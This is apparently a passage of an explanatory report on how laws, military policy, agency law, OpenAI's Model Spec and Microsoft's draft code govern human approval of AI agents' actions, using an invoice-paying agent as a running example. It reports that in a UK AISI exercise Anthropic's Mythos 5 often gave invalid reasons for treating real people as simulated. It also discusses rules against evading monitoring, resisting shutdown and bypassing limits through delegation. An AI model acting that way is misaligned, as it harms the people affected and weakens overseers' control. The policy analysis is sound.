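American rules are a patchwork. In April 2026 US bank regulators issued guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank loses money or breaks the law by relying on a faulty model. Such guidance normally leads banks to test a model before relying on it, but this version excludes agentic AI. Banks must still operate safely and follow payment and consumer law, but the guidance leaves them to decide what to check before a payment agent starts work. Saxena's account of banks whose agents gained powers step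 by step suggests that some would benefit from more help.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the act and two rival proposals would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

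Approval of this kind could address dangers that come from the model itself, which ordinary firms have little ability to investigate. But thousands of businesses may later build agents on one approved model, each with different tools. A regulator that approves the model in January can't know that a furniture maker will connect it to a bank account in June, so the furniture maker would still have to decide how much authority to give the agent.

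The US military has a more developed sequence. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Senior officials must review most such weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. In the second review, they consider whether the finished weapon has met the requirements in tests. Some defensive systems are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that protect ships from sudden mass missile attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

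The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. These rules bind the department's staff, but they are departmental policy, so the department can change them without a vote in Congress.

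### Authorisation and ratification

None of these instruments determines what happens when a manager discovers an unauthorised order and decides she wants it. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long allowed a principal to authorise an act beforehand or ratify it afterwards. If the principal ratifies, or accepts, an unauthorised act, the law treats it as if she had authorised it from the start.

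The rules for human agents don't fully apply to software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a standard summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed its actions. An AI agent's order may therefore bind a firm that never ratifies it. Still, the limits on ratification help show what approval after the fact can achieve.

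Suppose the invoice agent orders £1,400 of varnish, which is over its limit, and a court applies the ordinary rules. If the manager accepts the order on Friday, it counts from the day the agent placed it. But her acceptance doesn't bind her if she didn't know an important fact, such as that the price had doubled. She also has to accept the whole order, so she can't keep the varnish and reject the price.

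Ratification can also come too late. Under the Restatement, it fails if the other side has withdrawn, or if circumstances have changed so much that holding that side to the deal would be unfair. For example, if an agent sells a house without authority and it burns down before the owner ratifies the sale, the owner can't hold the buyer to the contract. English law gives the other side less protection. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), the Court of Appeal let a company ratify an agent's acceptance of an offer after the person who made the offer had tried to withdraw it.

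The firm must also generally ratify an act before the deadline for that act. If the right to renew a lease ends on 30 June and the agent renews it that day without authority, ratifying the renewal on 2 July is usually too late. Ratification also can't take away rights that someone else has acquired in the meantime. If the supplier sells its last varnish to another customer on Thursday, the furniture maker's acceptance on Friday doesn't entitle it to those tins.

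Ratification changes who is legally bound by an act but does not undo its effects. If the email disclosed a supplier's bank records, they remain exposed after the manager approves it. If the email was also unlawful, her approval may make the firm's liability clearer, because a principal who ratifies a wrong takes responsibility for it.

A principal can also ratify an agent's action without meaning to. If the manager sees the varnish order in her Friday review, uses the varnish and never objects, a court may treat her conduct as acceptance. Reviewing actions afterwards therefore requires a way to reject what the agent did, and someone who uses it promptly.

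### OpenAI's Model Spec and Microsoft's draft code

Developers also write rules about what their models should do when nobody is approving each step. OpenAI updated its public rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company did so because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

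OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who can change them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes five levels. No instruction in a conversation can override a root-level rule. OpenAI sets system-level rules, developers can change developer-level rules, and users can override user-level rules with explicit instructions. Guidelines are the weakest level, and even an implied preference can override them.

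#### Acting without fresh approval

Under the Spec, a model needs "explicit and specific permission" for side effects that would burden the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, or harm other people beyond what social norms accept. It doesn't need to ask again about effects that the request plainly includes. In one of the Spec's examples, which matches the furniture maker's case, an agent that pays invoices automatically should ask before paying one with changed bank details, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

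That is the right answer, but an easy one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. A harder case might be an invoice 20 per cent above the usual amount from a supplier that has just announced a price rise.

The October update also moved the rule on side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets this but reports an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice, because users could already give permission. The change might matter when the side effects fall on other people. A user who tells the agent to stop asking can waive questions about their own money, but it is less clear why they should be able to waive them on a supplier's behalf. Other rules in the Spec, including those on minimising harm, still give outsiders some protection.

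Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). An agent can use this kind of ranking to settle a conflict it has recognised, but the ranking helps less with the unusual invoice, where the agent must first work out whether paying would conflict with what its principal wants. The Spec's test of what a request implies addresses that question, though it relies on the model to apply it well.

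#### Stopping and failing

The two documents' rules on stopping a model are much more alike. A new root-level section of the Spec requires models to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut them down, and to obey instructions to pause or stop. A model may object through legitimate channels, but it may not hide information or evade monitoring, however confident it is that the people are wrong. Microsoft's draft also requires models to accept shutdown.

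Microsoft addresses failure more directly by requiring its models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The Spec has a similar effect. Mowshowitz notes its new rule that models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. If the invoice agent can't pay a bill within its limits, it isn't allowed to start a helper with fewer restrictions, so it has to ask or leave the bill unpaid.

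Under the Spec, models should also treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. This rule matters because, in the UK AISI exercise in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating real people as simulated. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects can be just as real.

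Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, but neither can itself stop a model from behaving otherwise. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training when the draft was published, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Companies can also change their rules quickly. The October Spec was the eighth version since May 2024, so a firm that relied on one of its rules would need to notice if that rule was moved or removed.

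### Where the instruments agree and what they leave open

The table compares the instruments already in place or adopted that set requirements for agents or other autonomous systems.

| Instrument | What must come first | Does it bind? | Who decides which actions need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Before sale, the means to monitor, override and stop a high-risk system | By law, from December 2027 for Annex III uses | Mostly the provider and the deploying organisation; the Act itself for biometric matches |
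| Singapore's framework | Before deployment, enforced limits; before significant actions, approval | No | The deploying organisation; users can add more |
| Five Eyes guidance | Before the actions that designers select, approval | No | The system's designers |
| Directive 3000.09 | Before development and again before fielding, senior review | Within the US Defense Department | Officials, commanders and operators, within the approved design |
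| OpenAI's Model Spec | Before large or unexpected side effects, permission | Only as company policy | OpenAI sets the default; the model applies it, and users can change it |

All five have people set limits or build in controls before the system acts, and none makes a person approve every action. Four clearly leave it to people to decide which actions need approval. The Model Spec is a partial exception, because in practice the model judges which side effects a request implies. A principal who uses an OpenAI model can still follow the Five Eyes guidance by listing the actions that need approval and having a gate enforce the list.

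The laws and guidance are much vaguer about how good human oversight has to be. Article 14 requires overseers who can understand and override a system, and Singapore's framework recommends training and auditing them, but neither sets a minimum share of bad actions that overseers must catch. An organisation could appoint trained people and give them a stop button, and they could still approve most of the dangerous commands they see, as the professional testers did. The laws and guidance also don't specify how much evidence would justify giving an agent more autonomy, and neither does Anthropic's constitution.

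It is also unclear when an automated reviewer may stand in for a person. Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, and Singapore's framework presents agents that monitor other agents as an addition to human oversight. A company might argue that its staff oversee the reviewer, which oversees the agent. This arrangement could satisfy a duty to keep people able to intervene, but it seems very unlikely to satisfy a rule that a human must approve a particular payment.

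Official guidance also leaves unclear how long an approval should last. Singapore's framework recommends limiting authority to a set time or session, but presents CodeBuddy's permanent command approvals as a case study in good oversight. Until regulators are more specific, each firm has to set its own conditions for when an approval stops being valid and have the gate check them.
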